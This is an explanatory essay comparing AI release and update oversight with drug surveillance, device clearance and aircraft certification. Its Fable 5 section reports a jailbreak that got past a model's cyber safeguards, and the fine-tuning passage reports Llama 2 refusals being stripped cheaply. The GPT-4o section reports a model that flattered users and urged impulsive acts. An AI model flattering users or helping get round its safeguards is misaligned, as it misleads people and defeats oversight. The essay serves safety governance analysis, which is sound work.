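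| Part of the service | Does continuous delivery suit it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Website, billing and ordinary server software | Yes | Most faults show quickly, and engineers can usually undo them |
| Prompts that affect tone or layout | Yes, after automated tests | The developer can restore the old text, though a small edit may have unexpected effects |
| Stricter filters | Yes | The main risk is blocking legitimate requests |
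| Looser filters | Only after a separate review | A short trial can miss rare, grave harms |
| New tools and permissions | Only where people can reverse the model's actions | Rollback does not recover leaked data or cancel a payment |
| A new model on the developer's computers | Only after a launch review | The change is large, and misuse may go unnoticed |
| Published weights | No | The developer cannot recall them |

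A developer that runs a new model on its own computers can combine a formal gate with continuous delivery. Reviewers first look for grave harms by having experts try to cause them in closed tests. If they approve the model, the developer sends it a small share of ordinary traffic to find common faults that the reviewers missed. The developer should also decide beforehand which results will trigger a rollback and who can order one.

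## Monitoring after release in place of review before it

A trial on a small share of traffic lasts hours or days, so it can miss harms that are rare or slow to develop. Clinical trials can miss such harms too, so drug regulators also rely on post-market surveillance, the systematic search for harms after a product is in use. If surveillance worked well enough, a developer could release a product sooner and find the remaining faults later.

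### How regulators watch a drug

Surveillance begins with reports to FDA. Doctors and patients can report problems they suspect a drug caused, and companies must report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days of learning of them. FDA moved these reports to a new database in March 2026. The agency screens them for signals, which are hints of possible harm strong enough to deserve investigation.

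The proportional reporting ratio is one way to find a signal. Suppose FDA has 200 reports about the migraine pill, and 20 of them mention liver damage. It also has 100,000 reports about all other drugs, and 1,000 of them mention liver damage. Liver damage makes up 10% of the pill's reports and 1% of the others, so the ratio is 0.10 / 0.01 = 10.

Investigators usually set a threshold. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* required at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. A chi-squared value that high means chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The pill's value is about 160, so it would pass easily.

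We can't use the ratio to work out how often the pill damages the liver, because nobody has counted the people who took it. Twenty cases among 10,000 patients would be 1 in 500, while 20 among 10 million would be 1 in 500,000. FDA also warns that it doesn't receive a report of every case, that some reports are duplicates, and that a report doesn't prove the drug caused the harm. The ratio can also change when the risk doesn't. If a news story about nausea prompted 200 more reports about the pill, liver damage would make up only 20 of 400 reports and the ratio would drop to 5.

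Researchers can use health records to estimate the rate of a side effect because the records include patients who stayed well. FDA's Sentinel system sends queries to insurers and health systems, which search their own records. If 40 of 20,000 patients on the pill had liver damage, compared with 10 of 20,000 similar patients on another migraine drug, the rates would be 1 in 500 and 1 in 2,000. The two groups may still differ in ways the records don't show.

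FDA can also order a company to run further studies. Of 110 new drugs and biologics approved from 2009 to 2012, 97 had at least one such requirement, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. FDA restricts the distribution of especially dangerous drugs. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. When FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, only registered doctors and pharmacies could supply it, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests.

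Withdrawing a drug is the last resort, and companies usually do it before FDA forces them to. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* argues that the agency's power falls sharply once a product is on the market.

### Years between approval and warning

Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 had had a serious safety event, as KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* reported. The 123 events included 61 new black-box warnings, 59 public safety announcements and three withdrawals, according to Medical Xpress (2017). Events were more common among drugs approved near a deadline, which fits what Carpenter found.

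These figures partly show surveillance working, since somebody found each problem and acted on it. Few of the drugs were dangerous enough to be withdrawn from the market. But the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and patients kept taking the drugs in the meantime.

The painkiller Vioxx shows why a drug's harms can take so long to discover. FDA approved it in 1999, mainly for arthritis. In a large trial the following year, patients taking Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as those taking an older drug, naproxen. The maker, Merck, suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. FDA added the finding to the label in 2002, but doctors kept prescribing Vioxx. In September 2004 a trial that compared it with a placebo found about twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew it. FDA's David Graham and colleagues later estimated that the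 drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Voluntary reports were a poor way to find this harm because some arthritis patients would have had heart attacks anyway. Merck settled the question with a controlled trial, and it could have run a placebo-controlled trial years earlier.

Under accelerated approval, FDA can approve a drug based on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the company has to confirm the benefit afterwards. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and about a third of those had a trial running past its original deadline. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial showed no benefit in 2019, but FDA didn't withdraw it until 2023. In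 December 2022, Congress gave FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

Accelerated approval can still be worthwhile for patients who would die waiting. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. FDA had converted 33 to ordinary approval, 11 had left the market and eight had not yet been converted. FDA took safety action on 36 of the 52 after approval. For most of the 36, this included a new warning on the label, a milder step than those Downing and colleagues counted.

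### When monitoring can replace review

The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more people it harms. A fault that injures ten people a day would injure about 40 if the developer took four days to notice it and withdraw the product, and about 15,000 if that took 4.2 years, the median time to a drug's first safety event.

Monitoring can therefore replace an earlier review only if people will notice the harm, trace it to the product, and have time to stop it. The harm must also be limited and reversible. The table applies these conditions to four uses of AI.

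| Condition | Advice from a chatbot | An agent in a company's systems | Knowledge for building a weapon | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Often, if the user can check the answer | Often, if the company reads its logs | Rarely before an attack | Rarely, because the developer can't see how people use the model |
| They can trace it | Usually, from the stored conversation | Usually, if logs separate the agent's actions from other people's | With difficulty | With difficulty |
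| There is time to interrupt | Usually | Sometimes, but deleting files takes seconds | Sometimes, if monitors notice the attempt | Seldom |
| The damage is limited | Often | If the agent has narrow permissions | No | No |
| People can reverse it | Often, but not after an injury | Only for some actions | No | No, because copies remain |

Chatbots meet the conditions best for ordinary mistakes and less well for harm that builds up gradually. A lonely user may become more deluded over two months of conversations without any single answer looking dangerous, and relatives may not know that a chatbot was involved.

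Developers and customers can make monitoring more useful for agents by limiting what an agent can do without approval. If an agent only drafts payments and a person approves them each evening, there is time to catch an error before the money is sent, whereas if the agent sends payments itself, monitoring may only show where the money went.

Knowledge that could help someone build a weapon fails the test most clearly. An attacker keeps what he learned after his account is closed, and the attack itself may be the first sign of misuse. Published weights also fail the test, so the developer has to check the model before publishing them.

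### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government forced the first withdrawal of a widely used AI model. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), inside and outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

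Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on 11 June, on a call with White House officials that was meant to be about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

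A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An export-control order that arrived at 5:21 p.m. barred foreign nationals from using the models without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

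Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

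### Was the danger real?

Anthropic maintains that it was minor. In Amazon's report, Fable identified some software flaws and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

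David Sacks, a White House adviser, disagreed. He argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported that Sacks also said Anthropic's chief executive had refused officials' request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. The source at Anthropic said the government had given no details of the threat. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China of using the bypass, but no evidence of this has become public, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it in their talks.

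The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* made a stronger argument against Anthropic. The company considered the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so if people could easily get past those safeguards, the public version might be dangerous too.

Anthropic's comparison with other models, the most specific evidence available, suggests that withdrawing Fable removed little immediate danger, because anyone could get the same help from models that stayed on sale. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and its account is also the source for the claim that government testers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". On 12 June, officials couldn't yet know whether the same trick would unlock more dangerous help, so they had good reason to investigate urgently, but they had no agreed procedure for doing so.

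### What a working recall system would have done

FDA sorts recalls into three classes according to how likely the product is to cause serious harm. A recall plan also covers how far the recall extends, since a company may need to recover a drug only from wholesalers, or from patients as well. There was no agreed comparable scale for jailbreaks in June, but Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily other people could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. But a developer shouldn't be the only one to score faults in its own model.

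With such a system, Amazon could have sent its report to a public body with testers on standby, and the government's response would not have begun with a remark made during an unrelated call. The testers would have reproduced the bypass and tried the same tasks on rival models. Meanwhile, Anthropic could have sent all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model and left Fable available for other work. Any order would have included reasons, an expiry date, and the results Anthropic needed to show before Fable could return.

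*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an agency with legal powers of this kind. Rasser argues that the government needed a proper process for judging the evidence, even if its technical case was sound. The ban based on nationality also had a doubtful legal basis, because a foreigner who uses a model on an American server doesn't take the software out of the country. It was badly aimed too, since an American criminal could misuse the same bypass.

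A recall system would still need to allow a complete shutdown before anyone had confirmed the danger, because a serious jailbreak could spread within hours. Anthropic switched Fable off within five hours of receiving the order, which shows that such a shutdown is feasible for a model on the developer's own computers. A drug company can't retrieve medicine from people's homes that fast. But sudden withdrawal can also do damage. Nolan reports that a British member of parliament said UK hospitals had been using Fable. Such customers need a tested replacement before they come to depend on a model.

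### Who has to report an AI incident

Some developers now have to report serious incidents. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law will allow 72 hours. Under the European code of practice, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

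These rules are aimed mostly at harm that has already happened. A bypass that hurt nobody, like the one Amazon found, would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California. Aviation also collects reports of near misses. American pilots have been able to submit them confidentially to NASA since 1976, and regulators generally don't use the reports to punish pilots. AI laws could add a similar channel, but companies would have to trust it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned that the Fable order could discourage laboratories from being open with the government, according to Nolan.

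The AI Now Institute suggests that the FDA's database could be a model for AI incident reports. A public database would let researchers look for patterns across companies and calculate reporting ratios. It would also share the FDA database's weaknesses. For example, a burst of publicity about one chatbot would bring in many more reports about it.

An AI developer has an advantage over a drug company because it can count how often people use its product. If it finds 20 dangerous answers in a random sample of two million sessions, it can estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 sessions. The developer also needs records to investigate. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable to study jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this policy hurt it with customers. The policy also gives those customers less privacy.

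Developers' monitoring has caught serious misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. Over ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, banned the accounts it found and warned the organisations affected, but by then the attackers had broken into a small number of their targets. Monitoring probably prevented further damage, though we have only Anthropic's account of how well it worked. OpenAI was slower in July 2026, tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only after the attack was public.

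### Users as test subjects

Supporters of early release argue that real use is the best test. Millions of users try things that no tester would think of, and their use reveals which safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. A developer that waits for complete knowledge will never release anything, and will learn little about how people come to rely on its product. Drug regulators have moved somewhat in this direction, and *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes the FDA's growing emphasis on evidence collected after approval.

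The objection is that users haven't agreed to take part in a test. People in a drug trial learn about the known risks, can leave at any time, and have an ethics board to protect them. Someone who accepts a chatbot's terms of service may not know that the developer is still finding out what it does. Patients who take a newly approved drug are in a similar position, but regulators have judged the evidence first. In the European Union, the leaflets for many new drugs also carry a black triangle to show that regulators are monitoring the drug especially closely.

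Developers could do something similar by labelling new models as experimental, explaining what they don't yet know, and keeping the older model available to anyone who prefers it. That would answer much of the objection when the user bears the risk, but it wouldn't help other people. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the users of an AI system from its subjects, the people it is used on, who often have less power. A job applicant rejected by an employer's new model wouldn't have seen the label, and neither would a company whose network an agent broke into. The developer can't ask these people for consent, so it needs stronger evidence of safety before release when they would bear the harm.

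## When an updated product or model needs a new review

Evidence of safety applies to the version that reviewers tested, but developers keep changing a model after its release. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice on 100 of 10,000 test questions when reviewers approve it, and the developer allows each update to be up to 5% worse than the previous version. After ten updates that all follow this rule, the chatbot could give dangerous advice on 163 of the questions (100 × 1.05¹⁰), 63% more than the approved version.

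The developer might not notice the decline. We would expect about 105 bad answers from the first update, but chance can easily move such a count by 10 or more. The rise from 100 in the original to 163 in the tenth update is too large to be chance, but only someone who compares those two versions will see it.

Comparing every update with a fixed baseline, such as the version first reviewed, would limit the total decline to 5%. But a fixed baseline can go out of date. If the fifth update cut the bad answers to 50, the sixth could give 105 and still pass.

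In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated both rules for software that detects a disease. They scored each version on sensitivity (the share of sick people it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other.

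In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell, so each pair of updates lowered both by 1.25 points. An approval rule that compared each update only with the last approved version left the software significantly worse on both measures. In another simulation, the proposed updates first improved, then went through periods of decline and recovery. The rule that compared updates only with the first version did worst there because it let the software lose its earlier gains.

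Feng and colleagues controlled the drift by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved before it. They also used stricter statistical tests, because the more updates a company proposes, the more likely it is that a bad one will pass by chance. The stricter tests made good updates harder to approve, so in the second simulation, comparing each update only with the last version gave better average performance. The method also assumes that the patient population stays much the same. If it changes, a version that did well on last year's patients may no longer be the right standard for comparison.

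An AI developer faces a similar problem when its tests go out of date. It can keep a copy of the originally reviewed version and run each new test on that copy for a baseline.

### The 737 MAX and its 1967 certificate

Aviation has a formal rule for deciding how much of a changed aircraft needs a new review. A new design must meet the latest safety regulations of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under the changed product rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved design can sometimes follow older regulations, for example for parts that the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the latest regulations would be impractical or add little safety. This is reasonable up to a point, because decades of safe flights are good evidence that an unaltered wing is safe.

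In March 2017, the FAA approved the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of an aircraft certified in 1967. Its larger engines affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each plane set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots lost control and crashed, killing 346 people.

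The FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the 737 MAX's flight controls. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, but the rule worked better for separate changes than for their cumulative effects, interactions between systems, and how pilots would respond, all of which it handled poorly.

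Boeing first designed MCAS as a fairly mild function for sharp turns at high speed, but during the review it made MCAS much more aggressive so that it would also work at low speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some certification documents still described the earlier design, and that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that assessed training needs did not fully understand what the software did.

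The FAA had delegated many of its decisions to Boeing employees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to delegation in general, which most aviation authorities use. But it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and that some engineers in the FAA's oversight office had little experience of key parts of the aircraft. It also heard reports of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

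*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, was harsher, calling the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the aircraft complied with the regulations. The staff replied that the regulations were at fault if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

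In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can act on critical flight controls without a pilot's command. It also requires the FAA to approve the company employees who make decisions on the agency's behalf, and forbids managers to interfere with their work. Congress kept the changed product rule but told the FAA to work with other countries on improving it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had wanted regulators to assess how every change affects the whole aircraft, and to define when an old design can no longer support modern safety features and needs a new certificate.

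The law also set a deadline after which newly certified airliners would need a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two versions of the MAX missed it, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. Boeing had argued that pilots who switch between versions of the 737 are safer if the cockpits are alike. That is a real advantage, but the same argument applies to every new version, so it could justify keeping an old design indefinitely.

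### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

Many medical devices reach American patients through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The predicate may have been cleared in the same way, so the last device that anyone tested in patients can be many generations back, or there may never have been one.

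DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant in which metal moves against metal, is the best-known failure. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced its ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades. FDA cleared the implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. Congress had meant high-risk devices like this one to go through a stricter approval process that requires clinical data, but a temporary exception from 1976 still covered 19 types of high-risk devices in late 2012.

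RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) explains that the ASR XL combined three features that had each appeared in earlier devices, but never together. Its chain of predicates went back to three hip implants from before 1976. Their makers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations far more often than with other hip implants.

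About 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy recalled the device worldwide in 2010. A clinical trial might have revealed the fault early, because the Australian joint registry showed a high rate of repeat surgery after nine months. The FDA has required full approval for metal-on-metal total hips since 2016.

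According to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), a manufacturer could still cite a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate, unless FDA had ordered its removal or a court had ruled against it.

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. A reviewer who compares a mesh only with its predicate may see a small difference, even if the mesh has little in common with its earliest ancestor.

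Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, propose a quick way to notice when small changes have added up to a new kind of product. FDA gives each type of device a product code, so a new code among the earlier devices that a device's clearance traces back to is a reason to look more closely. For one version of the da Vinci surgical robot, they found 50 devices with 15 codes, including forceps, freezing instruments and an operating table. The method is much faster than comparing the technical details of every earlier device, but it can't show that the robot is unsafe. They think laboratory tests control the risk of small changes in most cases.

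### Changes that FDA approves in advance

Software makers want to update their products far more often than makers of hip implants do, and a separate application for every update would delay improvements. FDA therefore lets the maker of an AI device submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If FDA approves the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without submitting another application. FDA finished its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025.

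According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a plan has three parts. The first describes the changes the company intends to make. The second sets out how the company will develop and test each change, including the results an update must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. For software that looks for tumours in lung scans, a plan might allow the company to retrain it on images from new hospitals but not to adapt it for liver scans.

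Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has been updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes the conditions. The company had to show that the updated software met the same fixed targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. The company tested it on patients whose data had not been used in training.

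These plans work only for changes that the company can foresee. Feng and colleagues point out that a company has good reason to describe as wide a range of changes as FDA will allow. They also note that FDA's first proposal, in 2019, did not specify how the tests should work. If FDA approves a weak test, the company can use it for every later update. So far, most companies don't use a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024.

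The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those used in medicine. A "substantial modification" will require a new assessment unless the provider described the change in the original assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed that description must be.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had no comparable list of permitted changes when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in April 2025. It had already made five major updates to the model in about a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April update went wrong.

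The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory and newer data. One rewarded the model in training for answers like those users had given a thumbs up. Each change looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model from flattering people. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

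OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour generally gave good results. Its safety tests focused on deliberate misuse, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too agreeable to everyone. In a trial with a small share of users, most signs suggested that people liked the new version. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), though OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

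Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several were worried about its tone. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the numbers were favourable and users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and reached everyone the next day, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

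OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trial looks good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

The update resembles the hip implant because OpenAI combined parts that had each looked acceptable alone. It also shows a risk in asking users which of two versions they prefer. If people slightly prefer the more flattering answer each time, a developer that follows their preferences can make the model more flattering with every update. OpenAI had a fixed standard, the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, but had not turned that part into a test that updates had to pass.

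Letting testers' impressions block a launch also has a drawback, because nobody can set a pass mark for an impression in advance. OpenAI could instead decide beforehand how to respond when testers have doubts. For example, if two testers raise the same concern, it could delay the update for a week while someone designs a test for that concern.

### What now triggers a reassessment

For models covered by European law, OpenAI promises to reassess the risks and update its report on the model if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting them no longer hold. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's abilities, new uses or connections to OpenAI's systems that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. Every six months, it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need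 updating.

OpenAI doesn't consider it necessary to update the report if the model's abilities haven't materially changed since the last report. This is better than comparing each version only with the one before, because small changes can add up to a material one. But someone has to measure the total change, and OpenAI decides what "materially" means. A check every six months may also come late. If each weekly update made a model give 5% more bad answers, it would give more than 3.5 times as many after 26 weeks.

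OpenAI can also leave a report unchanged if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That saves work on a model that is about to be retired, but it makes less sense if customers keep using the old model.

Some earlier policies set numerical thresholds for a new assessment. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods, or after six months' worth of improvements from further training and similar techniques. Under its first framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in further training. Both companies have since revised these policies. Such thresholds leave less to a company's judgement, but they can miss a small amount of training that greatly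 changes a model's behaviour.

The European code of practice eases some requirements for companies if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In general, the reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the code. The new model must not score meaningfully higher on quick tests of dangerous abilities, raise new kinds of risk, or differ in any other way that would foreseeably make it more dangerous. Requiring a fully assessed reference model helps prevent a long line of models that nobody has tested thoroughly, like the predecessors of the ASR XL, though the exception for older models weakens this protection.

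Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as training the original did. If the original took three million chip-hours to train, another company could normally spend up to a million more on the same type of chip without taking on those duties.

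This rule spares thousands of small businesses that adapt a model for their own customers, and officials can check it if the companies keep records. But computing power is a poor guide to danger. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The model's abilities hardly changed, but any earlier evidence that it would refuse dangerous requests no longer applied.

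### Anthropic loosens its biology filter

A developer can also make a model more dangerous without further training, by relaxing a filter around it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all questions about biology, because its tests suggested the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. When the filter detects a forbidden subject, it sends the request to a less capable model.

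In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower filter. Anthropic had rewritten the rules separating allowed from forbidden subjects, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter on new examples. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Fable 5 can now explain laboratory results or help a doctor with clinical work, but the filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design.

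Starting with a strict filter and relaxing it later is sensible because mistakes are easier to notice in a strict filter than in a loose one. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

But the 85% figure measures only the benefit of the change. Suppose the old filter diverted 10,000 requests and the new one diverts 1,500 of them. If ten of the other 8,500 came from people working on a weapon, the reduction would still be 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't say in its announcement how often the filter fails to.

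To find such failures, Anthropic can run both filters on the same stored requests and have experts examine only those that the old filter blocked and the new one allows. The experts would also have to write new attacks, because people who gave up on the old filter may try again once they hear it has changed. If Anthropic relaxes the filter again, it should compare the result with the launch version as well as the August one, because each change could let through a few more harmful requests.

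### How much evidence still applies after a change

Developers can decide what to retest by asking which earlier results depended on the part they changed. The table starts with the changes that leave the least earlier evidence usable.

| Change | Earlier evidence that still applies | What needs testing again |
|---|---|---|
| New weights from a new training run | Little, apart from test methods and knowledge of past failures | Abilities, behaviour and safeguards |
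| Further training of the same model | A rough idea of its abilities | Behaviour in general, refusals, and any dangerous ability that the training may have improved |
| New tools or permissions | Results from conversation without tools | What the model can do with the tools, how much damage it can cause, and whether outsiders can plant instructions |
| Longer tasks without supervision | Results on short tasks | Whether errors build up, how the model responds to obstacles, and whether monitoring still works |
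| New standing instructions (prompts) | Most results on what the model is able to do | Tone, refusals and responses to hostile users |
| A changed filter | Results on the model itself | Harmful requests that get through and harmless ones that don't |

A change near the bottom of the table can still be dangerous. Loosening a filter doesn't change the evidence about a model's abilities, but the reviewers may have accepted those abilities only because the old filter was there. If so, the developer has to review that decision but doesn't need to repeat the capability tests.

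When a developer makes several changes at once, it should test the finished combination, since separate tests would have missed the problem with GPT-4o. It should start from the change that leaves the least earlier evidence valid. For instance, if it adds a tool and retrains the model to use it, the retraining may invalidate earlier refusal results even for ordinary conversation.

A developer could write much of this into a plan before launch, as makers of AI medical devices do. The plan might allow monthly training on customer-service conversations, as long as no update gives dangerous answers more often than the launch version or any version since, within a stated margin for chance. It could require a full review if the model gains access to customers' accounts or if its score on a cyberattack test rises by a set amount, and after 12 updates even if neither happens. Someone outside the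 team that made a change should decide whether the plan covers it, because the team can save weeks of work by calling the change minor.
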